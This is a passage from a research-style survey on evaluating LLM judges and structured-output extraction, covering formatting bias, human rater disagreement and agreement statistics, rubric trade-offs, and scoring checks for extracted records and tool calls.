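The scores that changed moved by just over one point on average and were not necessarily worse. Reversing the rubric raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584. Adding a full-mark reference answer changed more of GPT-4o's scores than any other modification, yet it gave some of the best correlations in the study. Reference answers with scores of 1 to 4 were riskier because several judges tended to give scores close to the reference's.

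Some of these changes are probably noise, because judges can change their verdicts between runs even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges at this setting, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Li, Dou and colleagues also used temperature zero but treated the scores as repeatable. A test of formatting needs to measure this noise too.

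### A paired reformatting test

Suppose a developer's model has written 200 answers in markdown, and a judge compares each one with an older model's answer in plain prose. The developer can measure the effect of the markdown as follows:

1. Use a program to make a plain copy of each new answer by removing the markup and leaving the words alone. A model asked to rewrite the answer might change its content or length. Set aside tables and code, where the layout carries meaning.
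2. Keep the older answers, the rubric, the judge's version and the verdict format the same.
3. Judge both versions in both orders. Count a win or a loss only if the two orders agree, and otherwise record a tie.
4. Run everything again unchanged. Two runs take 1,600 calls to the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.
5. Count the outcomes that differ between the layouts, then subtract the average number that differ between unchanged runs, as Yorke does.

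These are invented results from the first run:

| Outcome with markdown | Win when plain | Tie when plain | Loss when plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (104) | 76 | 18 | 10 |
| Tie (36) | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Loss (60) | 3 | 6 | 51 |

Removing the markdown changed 53 outcomes (26.5%). Rerunning the test with the formatting unchanged altered 24 outcomes with markdown and 20 without, an average of 22. If the average across all four pairings of a markdown run with a plain run is also 53, removing the markdown changed about 31 more outcomes than noise alone would (15.5% of the answers), though the test can't identify which ones.

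In the first run, removing the markdown made 39 outcomes worse for the model and 14 better. If layout had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. If a tie counts as half a win, the model's score fell from 61% to 53%, so 8 percentage points of its original score depended on the markdown.

The average would have hidden these changes if they had gone equally in both directions. Yorke found nearly this with new criteria that put accuracy first. They changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns did, but moved the overall score by only half a point. Such changes hardly affect a comparison of two models, but they matter if the individual verdicts become training labels.

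The test shows that layout affects the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. People could judge that by reading a sample of the 53 changed cases, although they may disagree too. Close cases need the most attention because, in Yorke's reruns, 43.4% of tied outcomes changed, compared with about 5% of outcomes with a clear winner.

A developer can test the effect of the verdict's format in the same way, by keeping the answers fixed and changing the output instructions. Reversing the order of the answers isn't possible when the judge scores them one at a time.

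### What bias-bounded scoring costs

Developers can't remove every feature that might sway a judge. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a way to limit the effect on the scores. They measure how much the scores typically move when an answer's formatting changes, pull every score $x$ towards a centre $\mu$, and add random noise:

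$$x' = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\mu + \text{noise}$$

The method guarantees that a change in formatting will move the scores by more than a tolerance $\tau$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. If $\Delta$ is the typical movement before the adjustment, the shrinking factor must satisfy

$$\alpha < \frac{\tau}{\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.02. Then $\alpha$ must be below 0.1. Two models that averaged 4.2 and 3.6, with a centre of 3, would end up at about 3.12 and 3.06. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, and noise may obscure the remaining difference.

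In tests with four judges on a 500-question benchmark, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings. The correlation is a poor measure of the lost distinctions, because shrinking all scores by the same factor leaves it unchanged. It is also unclear how strict the guarantee was, because the paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in its abstract but 0.05 in its experimental settings.

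A more basic problem is that shrinking preserves the order of the scores, even where bias produced it. If markdown put one model ahead of another, that model stays ahead unless the noise reverses them. The guarantee does not depend on the noise, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on it. Shrinking also reduces real gaps by the same factor as biased ones.

That can still stop a program from acting on a small, unreliable lead, as long as the developer doesn't also shrink the required lead. But Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate, and the guarantee covers only biases no larger than those they measured. Correcting the judge's errors is a separate task that needs trusted labels. Stripping the markup before judging is a simpler way to handle layout, and it doesn't compress the differences between models.

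## How raters read the same rubric differently

Layout can sway an LLM judge, but people who grade the same text by the same rules also disagree, so it is unclear whose score the judge should match. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded 15 essay answers on company and partnership law. For each essay, the examiners and 26 LLM judges worked from the same question, official regulation and model answer.

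The regulation sets a range of marks out of ten for each level of reasoning. These are the ranges for an essay that reaches the correct conclusion:

| Reasoning | Marks |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Some | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

One essay correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment for a refrigerator. It discussed good faith but never cited section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that the model answer treats as decisive. Examiner A gave it 1, B gave it 7 and C gave it 8. All three noticed the missing citation, but Examiner A thought it made the reasoning unusable, while B and C saw it as a gap in good reasoning. Both readings are defensible, because the regulation has no rule for a correct conclusion that lacks a decisive citation. The three LLM judges that the researchers studied most closely also identified the omission, and gave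 the essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

Candidates need roughly half marks to pass, so if an automatic checker passed this essay, the result would be a false pass by A's reading but correct by B's.

### The reference rater changes the result

The examiners split the same way on two more answers: A gave them 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 7. These three answers have a large effect on how good a judge looks. The table shows the correlation between each of four judges' scores and each examiner's over all 15 answers. A correlation of 1 means the scores match perfectly in pattern.

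| Judge | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

A developer who used A's marks as the answer key would prefer Qwen to Sonnet, and one who used B's or C's would prefer Sonnet. But Qwen's marks don't reflect A's reading of the rubric. They averaged 4.5 on the three contested answers, while A's averaged 1.3, and they correlate with A's mainly because of the other 12 answers.

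Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 judges as agreeing with B and C, and none as reproducing A's reading. The 22 include every judge that averaged at least 5 on the contested answers. That threshold is generous, since B and C gave those answers marks from 6 to 8. In the table of individual results, 16 judges averaged between 6 and 8. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, giving 1 and 0.5 to two of the contested answers but 5.5 to the refrigerator essay.

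Developers often choose the judge that best matches the average of a human panel. If two of three panel members read the rubric the same way, this method favours judges that apply it that way too, and the minority reading disappears without anyone deciding it was wrong.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same label. It can look impressive when most of the agreement would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

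$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, reports that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Solving for $p_e$ gives an expected chance agreement of about 71%.

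Kappa compares two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number, and can treat a gap between 7 and 8 as smaller than one between 1 and 8:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical marks, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' marks for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and about 0 if their marks for one answer differ as much as marks picked at random. Three of the Thai answers show how it works:

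| Answer | A | B | C | Squared differences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong essay | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Weak essay | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| Refrigerator essay | 1 | 7 | 8 | 36, 49, 1 | 28.7 |

The average of the last column is 10.2, and the average over all 36 possible pairs of these nine marks is 17.7, so alpha is 1 − 10.2/17.7 = 0.42. Without the refrigerator essay, alpha would be 0.94.

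The same pattern holds across all 15 answers, where $D_o$ is 5.97 and $D_e$ is 9.31, so alpha is 0.36. Leaving out the three contested answers raises alpha to 0.73. For the five answers to the question that caused the disagreement, alpha is −0.34, meaning the examiners' scores differed more for the same answer than for randomly paired answers.

Agreement among the three closely studied LLM judges was 0.77 on all 15 answers, but it would be just as high if all three had misread the regulation. The sample is also tiny. When the researchers resampled the 15 answers, the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha ran from −0.09 to 0.71.

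When nearly every label is the same, a measure that corrects for chance can be low even though raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot replies, both mark 94 as safe, and each flags three that the other passes. They agree on 94%. But each marks 97% as safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 94.2% and kappa is −0.03. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, encountered this "kappa paradox" because its raters gave nearly everything the same score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) addresses the problem by reporting raw agreement next to alpha, which helps readers distinguish real inconsistency from an effect of lopsided labels.

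### What a pooled label hides

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one *pooled label*, such as the median, and use it as the answer key. On a five-point scale, ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 5 both have a median of 3, even though the raters agree in the first case and span the whole scale in the second.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined the individual ratings in three software benchmarks. In one, six people had rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' descriptions of changes to their code. The figures below concern ratings of how well each message explained what had changed.

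| Spread of the six ratings | Share of messages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 1.00 |
| One point | 46.5% | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 45.0% | 0.24 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.57 |

The six raters disagreed strongly on nearly half of the messages, which the overall alpha of 0.57 does not reveal. The 0.24 for those messages somewhat understates agreement, because selecting messages on which these raters disagreed is bound to lower the figure.

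Pooling ratings can also make a judge look better than people. On the half of the messages where raters disagreed most about how well the message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's rating. To give people the same advantage, He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

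On code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still led after this correction, beating the human baseline by 0.43 on contested summaries, where agreement between people was close to zero. But when a human rater took the judge's place and only the other two raters determined which summaries were contested, that rater also led, by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. A rater who takes no part in selecting the contested items has an advantage over those whose disagreement defines them, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence that it judges better than a person.

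Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the matched human baseline, depending on the criterion, though the gap for code readability was not significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

For studies that need a single score, He and colleagues propose one that sets random scoring at 0 and typical human agreement at 1. Each item is weighted by how much closer people's ratings are to one another than to random ratings. If all five ratings are equally common in the data, an item rated 5, 5, 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4, 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3, 5 has no weight. This weighting avoids rewarding a judge for matching a meaningless median, but it also removes the items that most need attention, so studies should report the share of contested items next to the score.

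Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable usually has to pick one. If people tend to choose "not toxic" when torn and a judge model tends to choose "toxic", the data show a disagreement where there may be none. In their test with five commercial models, the judge chosen the usual way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for such cases. They suggest letting raters select every option they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

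### Criteria that don't determine a winner

Raters who agree on every criterion may still have no basis for choosing between two responses. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but no weights, so both weightings below satisfy it.

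| Criterion | A | B | One weighting | Another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

Any weighting between these two is also allowed, so A's lead can lie anywhere from +0.40 to −0.40. Pan and colleagues treat a verdict as supported only if every permitted weighting favours the same response. If a response is better on some criteria and worse on none, any set of positive weights favours it. When the criteria conflict, as here, a judge that names a winner has added its own value judgement. If the judge doesn't state that value judgement, a program cannot tell the verdict from a supported one.

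To find out how often this happens, the researchers gave six open-weight models the exact result on each of five criteria, so the models did not need to read or score any text. They told the models to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to weight the criteria or take a majority vote among them. With reasoning turned off, all six models were right on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict between criteria. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, the rate at which they named an unsupported winner ranged from 8.85% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81.12% (GLM-4-9B).

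Many of these choices depended on which response came first. A model chose the same response in both orders in only 577 cases. In all of them, it chose the response that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this majority rule.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicting criteria. They also judged every pair without a conflict correctly, so they weren't avoiding errors by refusing to decide.

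Most rubrics, however, contain no such rule. When the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol was given the actual responses and the trade-offs were left unspecified, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgements of conflicting pairs. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption its verdict needed. With an explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400. The output format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole improvement.

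A rule also can't make a judge score the criteria as people do. The researchers picked pairs of responses from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, for which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements. Each verdict followed correctly from the model's scores for the criteria, but those scores showed no conflict.

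People's criterion scores are not interchangeable either. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to human scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, with no model involved. The result contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average of the other three raters' scores. The gap was similar when they used a single other rater's scores, so averaging did not cause it. Splitting a rubric into criteria shows where raters differ but does not remove their differences.

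If an application must have a winner, its owner can declare a trade-off by limiting how much each criterion counts. For a dataset with four criteria, the researchers limited each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40. A response that wins on three criteria and loses on one then leads by at least 3 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.20, which supports a verdict in its favor. These limits raised the share of comparisons with a winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The added verdicts contradicted the human's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts that needed no trade-off.

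### Does clearer wording help?

Rewriting the unclear parts of a rubric is the obvious way to reduce disagreement between judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a version of this that needs no human ratings. They split each rubric into small clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of five LLM judges, rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

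On news summaries, the rewrite raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting the control clauses produced little of that gain, so choosing the contested clauses mattered. But agreement with expert raters did not detectably change (−0.007 on a rank correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, no effect met the criteria the researchers set in advance.

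On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, although each difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that the editor was given the judges' reasons but not the raters', so it could resolve disputes in line with the judges' reasons.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of agreement can differ. Five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

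| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but their agreement with people reached only 58% and 66% of the human level. Their agreement with people reached 88% of that level on task quality, the one criterion with a checkable answer. Averaging more judges did not close the gap, because it reinforced the tendencies they shared. The choice of reference mattered here too, because comparing the judges with the average of the three people would have given a correlation of 0.519 on task quality, which looks better than human.

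In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with classifier-like models that return only a probability for each permitted answer. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On most sets, they also gave lower scores than people did. The automatic judges may be missing conventions that the human raters knew but the rubric left out.

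The largest gap was on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Of the human ratings, 36.3% were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for any of the three LLM judges. The human raters may have compared each essay with other learners' essays, and the judges with the literal description of the top level. Part of the gap arose because the researchers rounded up the 46.8% of human labels that fell halfway between two levels.

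Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory. The judges might also share tendencies from training, such as a tendency to avoid top marks. One of the classifier-like models, Perplexity's Decider, matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels using the same rubric text, about as many as a human rater (51.4%), so the text cannot be an obstacle for every model. A direct test would give the judges sample essays for each level or the raters' original instructions, but the researchers have not run one.

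Some evidence suggests that revisions help when they draw on human ratings. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) revised a checklist for appraising research after comparing people's answers with those of several models. Kappa between the models and people was 0.31 to 0.52 with the old checklist and 0.41 to 0.72 with the new one. The new range covers three datasets and the old range only one, so easier material may explain some of the rise. Earlier studies that Han and Kim cite found that concrete examples tend to improve agreement with people, while longer rubrics and model-written elaborations can reduce it.

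### Testing a rubric before using it

These results suggest a procedure for developers who want a judge to apply a rubric as people would:

1. **Split the criteria.** Ask about a fact separately from its consequence. "Does the essay cite section 1023/1?" is a question on which all three Thai examiners agreed. How many marks the omission costs is a question for the regulation.
2. **State the trade-offs.** Give weights, a range of weights or an order of priority, or specify that conflicting criteria produce no winner. Let a program apply this rule to the criterion scores and record any assumption added later.
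3. **Allow "undetermined".** Keep it separate from "equal", which means that neither response is better on any criterion. Decide in advance who will handle the undetermined cases.
4. **Pilot on borderline cases.** Have at least three people and the judge score them independently, give reasons, and mark every score they would accept as reasonable. If the raters noticed different facts, they may need more time or training. If they noticed the same facts but gave different scores, whoever is responsible for the rubric has to add a rule. Then test the new wording on fresh cases, and compare the judge with people as well as with other judges.
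5. **Report the disagreement.** Publish the individual ratings, raw agreement, alpha, and the judge's agreement with each rater. A hand-labelled audit of the checker needs the same details, because its labels depend on who wrote them.

The kind of rule needed in step 4 depends on whether the unclear term is ambiguous or vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call a term ambiguous if it has several separate meanings and vague if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, and a definition can settle which kinds count. "Unusable reasoning" is closer to vague, so examples on either side of the boundary would probably help more than a longer definition.

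For step 5, suppose that three people and a judge each accept or reject 200 replies, with these invented results:

| Human ratings | Replies | Judge matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 150 | 141 (94%) |
| Two against one | 50 | 31 (62%) |
| All replies | 200 | 172 (86%) |

The judge's overall score of 86% understates how well it does on clear cases and obscures how uncertain the labels are on the others. Its 62% on the 50 replies where raters split two to one is not clearly worse than a person's score. One of the three raters picked at random would match the majority 67% of the time, partly because that rater's own vote helps form it. Still, neither the judge nor a single rater should decide these replies alone. The nine errors on replies where all the raters agreed are a better place to look for faults in the judge.

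## Scoring components that catch wrong content in a valid record

Most fields in an extracted record need an answer key rather than a rubric. However, a score based on comparison with the key can count a harmless rewording the same as a serious mistake. Live systems usually have no key, so they need other checks to find wrong values.

### Seven scores for one record

In the Structured Output Benchmark, Singh and colleagues give a model a text, a question and a schema, and score the record it returns. The scorer breaks the record into *leaves*, the single values at the ends of its branches, and gives each a path such as `directors.0.name`. Let $G$ be the set of paths in the answer key, $P$ the set in the response, and $O$ the paths that occur in both. Three of the seven metrics are:

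$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : \text{key}[p] = \text{response}[p]\}|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{path recall} = \frac{|O|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{structure coverage} = \frac{2|O|}{|G| + |P|}$$

Value accuracy counts only exact matches. Path recall is the share of expected fields that are present, whatever they contain. Structure coverage also falls if the response has extra fields. The other four metrics are:

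- **JSON pass rate:** whether the response parses as an object or list and satisfies the schema.
- **Type safety:** the share of the response's values that have the type the schema requires.
- **Faithfulness:** the average word overlap between the expected values and the model's values.
- **Perfect response:** whether the whole record matches the key.

The name "faithfulness" is misleading because this metric compares the response with the answer key, not the source. Its partial credit can also score a wrong answer above a correct one. The incorrect "25 to 35" scores 0.57 against the key "15 to 35 years", while the correct "First of December" scores 0.40 against the key "December 1st".

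Singh and colleagues gave their 21 models (20 on audio) all inputs as text, using transcripts of the scanned pages and meetings, so the results don't measure how well the models process images or audio.

| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Its JSON pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% |
| Images | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% |
| Audio | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% |

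On text, the median JSON pass rate was 97.5%, and GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%. No model got more than 52.6% of its text records completely right.

The drop from text to audio is partly due to exact matching. One audio answer is the task "Write baseline for prototype", which a person could correctly word in many ways. Exact matching would also reject the correct answer "First of December". Gemini-2.5-Flash helped to prepare and check the answer keys, which may have given it an advantage in matching their wording.

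Gemma leads on images because more of its responses follow the schema, and a response that breaks the schema scores zero. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the accuracy on valid records, which is about 68% for both Gemma and GLM-4.7 and 71% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The three models passed on different records, so these figures don't establish which model reads best, but they give no evidence that Gemma's lead of almost 10 points comes from better reading.

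The benchmark's makers also rank their own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. On Interfaze's later leaderboard of 28 models, it is tenth, and Gemini-3.1-Pro has the new highest value accuracy on text, at 84.5%. The best results on images and audio are unchanged.

### Two film directors and five responses

One of the benchmark's records asks whether Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The source says that Ashby was an American film director and that Ippolito is an Italian one. Without its free-text field for reasoning, the expected record has five leaves:

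```json
{"directors": [
   {"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American"},
   {"name": "Ciro Ippolito", "nationality": "Italian"}],
 "are_same_nationality": false}
```

Five imperfect responses, all valid under the schema, would score as follows:

| Response | Value accuracy | Path recall | Structure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "United States" instead of "American" | 4/5 | 1 | 1 |
| `are_same_nationality` is `true` | 4/5 | 1 | 1 |
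| Directors in reverse order | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ippolito left out | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.75 |
| A third director added at the end | 5/5 | 1 | 0.83 |

"United States" is a harmless variant for most readers, but a false "same nationality" value gives the wrong answer to the question. Both responses score 4/5, and the other six metrics don't distinguish them either.

The reversed list contains no false statement but scores only 1/5, because the paths include each item's position. Scoring position is reasonable for the steps of a recipe but not for a set of directors.

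For text records, Singh and colleagues also set value accuracy to zero if structure coverage is below 0.95. The last two responses therefore score 0. Under these rules, adding an extra director lowers the score five times as much as answering the question wrongly. Every scoring rule involves such choices about severity, even if nobody has stated them.

A *cross-field check* tests whether the fields of one record agree, so it catches the wrong value without an answer key. If the two nationalities differ, `are_same_nationality` must be `false`. The check accepts "United States" because it still differs from "Italian". However, it would wrongly reject `true` for two Americans if the model wrote "American" for one and "United States" for the other. It would also miss the error in a record that called Ippolito American and answered `true`.

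### Support in the source text

A *source-support check* can catch made-up values without an answer key. The quote checks in the section on schemas are one kind, and a simpler kind searches the source for the value itself. This simpler check would reject "United States", which doesn't occur in the film text, but would accept "American" as Ippolito's nationality because the word appears in the sentence about Ashby.

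A genuine quote may also fail to support the extracted value, as *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out. For example, a clinical note might read "Father had rectal bleeding; patient reports none." A search for "rectal bleeding" would find a match, but the father had the symptom, not the patient. *VERGE* (2026), a system for extracting symptoms from clinical notes, therefore records who had each symptom and whether it was recorded as present or absent. To check a negative finding, it searches the whole note for evidence that the symptom was present.

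Searching the source works better for checking numbers than prose. In *VERDICT*, the study of chemistry articles, 231 of 235 extracted numbers occurred somewhere in the source article. Only 325 of 653 prose snippets shared most of their wording with it, and 115 had no matching run of eight words. Some of those snippets may be fair paraphrases, so low overlap is a reason to look at a snippet but doesn't prove it false.

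A value can also be genuine but in the wrong record. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models flat lists of records containing all the information needed to rewrite them as nested JSON, for example with each student under the right school and class. In the main test, with 48 records per list, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place. A source search would accept nearly all of the misplaced values.

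Of the misplacements the researchers could trace, 98.6% moved a whole record at once. The student's name and grade still belong together, so checking a record's fields against each other doesn't reveal the error. Catching it requires an answer key with full paths, or the school and class numbers from the input. If those numbers are available, an ordinary program can build the nested record, which is safer than having a model do it.

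Larger models made fewer of these errors. Gemma 4 31B placed 99.9% of values correctly in the main test, but got only 12 of 24 lists completely right when the structure was deeper. Sorting the input into output order and writing each record with its full path gave three smaller models perfect results on all 48 new lists.

A stricter version of source support requires the system to mark where on the page it found each value. LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software, tested this in its own *ExtractBench* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name in the section on schemas). A field counts only if the value is right and the marked box overlaps the true location enough. The best system, LlamaIndex's own product, scored 84.9% for finding the right page but 46.4% for finding the right words. Many of the other systems returned no boxes. People have to verify the true locations before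 this check can be used.

### What arithmetic can find

Financial documents suit cross-field checks because their numbers have to add up. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) had no answer key for an Indian state's budget, so it compared the sums of detailed entries with the printed totals, and totals in one table with those in another. A mismatch points to particular pages and rows, which a person can correct.

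The rules need some tolerance for rounding. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) accepts a relative difference of 0.5%. That is about 32 cents on the invoice for €64.50, but €500 on one for €100,000, so a misread digit can pass. The system also skips a rule when one of its fields has no value. This avoids rejecting invoices that print no subtotal, but output that leaves out a printed subtotal also skips the check. The system limits this problem by requiring at least one line item and a total.

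Checking sums also fails to catch errors that affect every number equally. If a report gives its figures in thousands and the model ignores this, the totals still agree. In the theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends reporting the arithmetic result separately from the evidence for each value, so that an unsupported value isn't overlooked because the numbers happen to add up.

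### Omitted and invented items

For lists, *recall* is the share of expected items that the model returned, which falls when the model omits items. *Precision* is the share of returned items that were expected, which falls when the model invents them. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with list answers, gives an example of an answer with two of the four expected items and no others, so its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.5.

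To count items fairly, the scorer must first decide which returned item corresponds to which expected one. LlamaIndex's benchmark ignores order and pairs records to minimize mismatched values, so the reversed list of directors would get full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those over fifty. LlamaIndex found that systems lost points on long documents mainly because they dropped whole records, not because they misread values. A source search on the remaining records would not have revealed the missing ones.

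*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) found the same imbalance when it used a small model to audit how fully materials simulation papers report their settings. A source check kept precision nearly perfect, but there were about eleven missed values for every false one. There was one required setting that the model never found, so the audit made the papers' reporting look less complete than it was.

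Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to notice, because the missing item isn't on the page. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models reviewed answer keys with planted errors and detected additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The ratio is smaller after subtracting the rate at which the models objected to clean keys. Detection was then 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance. The models also reviewed without extended reasoning. Omissions are plausibly harder for other reviewers to detect too, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much harder.

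Precision and recall need a complete answer key, since a correct item missing from the key is counted as invented. Without a key, a program can sometimes detect an omission by checking the output against a total or count printed in the source. If an invoice lists five items and the model returns four, the sum of the returned items won't match the subtotal.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

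A scorer can also compare the film record's reasoning field, which the scores above left out, with `are_same_nationality`. If the reasoning gives the directors' nationalities as American and Italian but the value is `true`, the record contradicts itself.

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that gave familiar operations invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on puzzles seven levels deep. In all 31, every written step was correct but the declared answer was wrong, so a check of the reasoning alone would have passed them.

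Comparing free-text reasoning with an answer usually requires an LLM judge, which adds its own errors. The check also doesn't test whether the reasoning is true. The judge's instructions in *SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that handle images, state that reasoning concluding "1+1=3" is consistent with the answer 3. A model that misreads Ippolito as American and then answers `true` also passes.

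### Declining to answer or to call a tool

Sometimes the right response is to give no value. Scoring this needs test cases where the correct answer is known to be absent, and it needs separate counts for the possible outcomes:

| | Model gives a value | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Source states the value | right or wrong | missed value |
| Source does not state it | invented value | correct abstention |

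*BatteryLake*, the battery-data system, is designed to answer as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit. Both requirements are necessary because a system could avoid all errors by always abstaining, or miss no values by always answering.

Combining results for blank and filled fields in one score can reward an empty response. LlamaIndex's benchmark gives credit for a correct null and treats a missing field as null. On a form with 100 single-value fields, 70 of them blank, an empty response would get 70 right. Reporting scores for blank and filled fields separately reveals this problem. The test should also use the production schema, because Usman found that removing the option to abstain can take a model from almost never inventing values to inventing them every time.

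Tool calls raise the same problem when no available tool fits the request. Luv Verma tested three models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard tool-use benchmark, using one set of requests that needed a particular call and another that needed none.

| Model | Right call when a tool fits | No call when none fits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% | 46.0% |
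| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 91.5% |

Llama and Mistral look equally good in the first column, but Mistral made a call on more than half of the requests that needed none. Every call from both models was already valid, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy.

The best model depends on the mix of requests. Qwen is the least accurate on calls, but at these rates it would handle the most requests correctly unless more than about 78% of them needed a tool.

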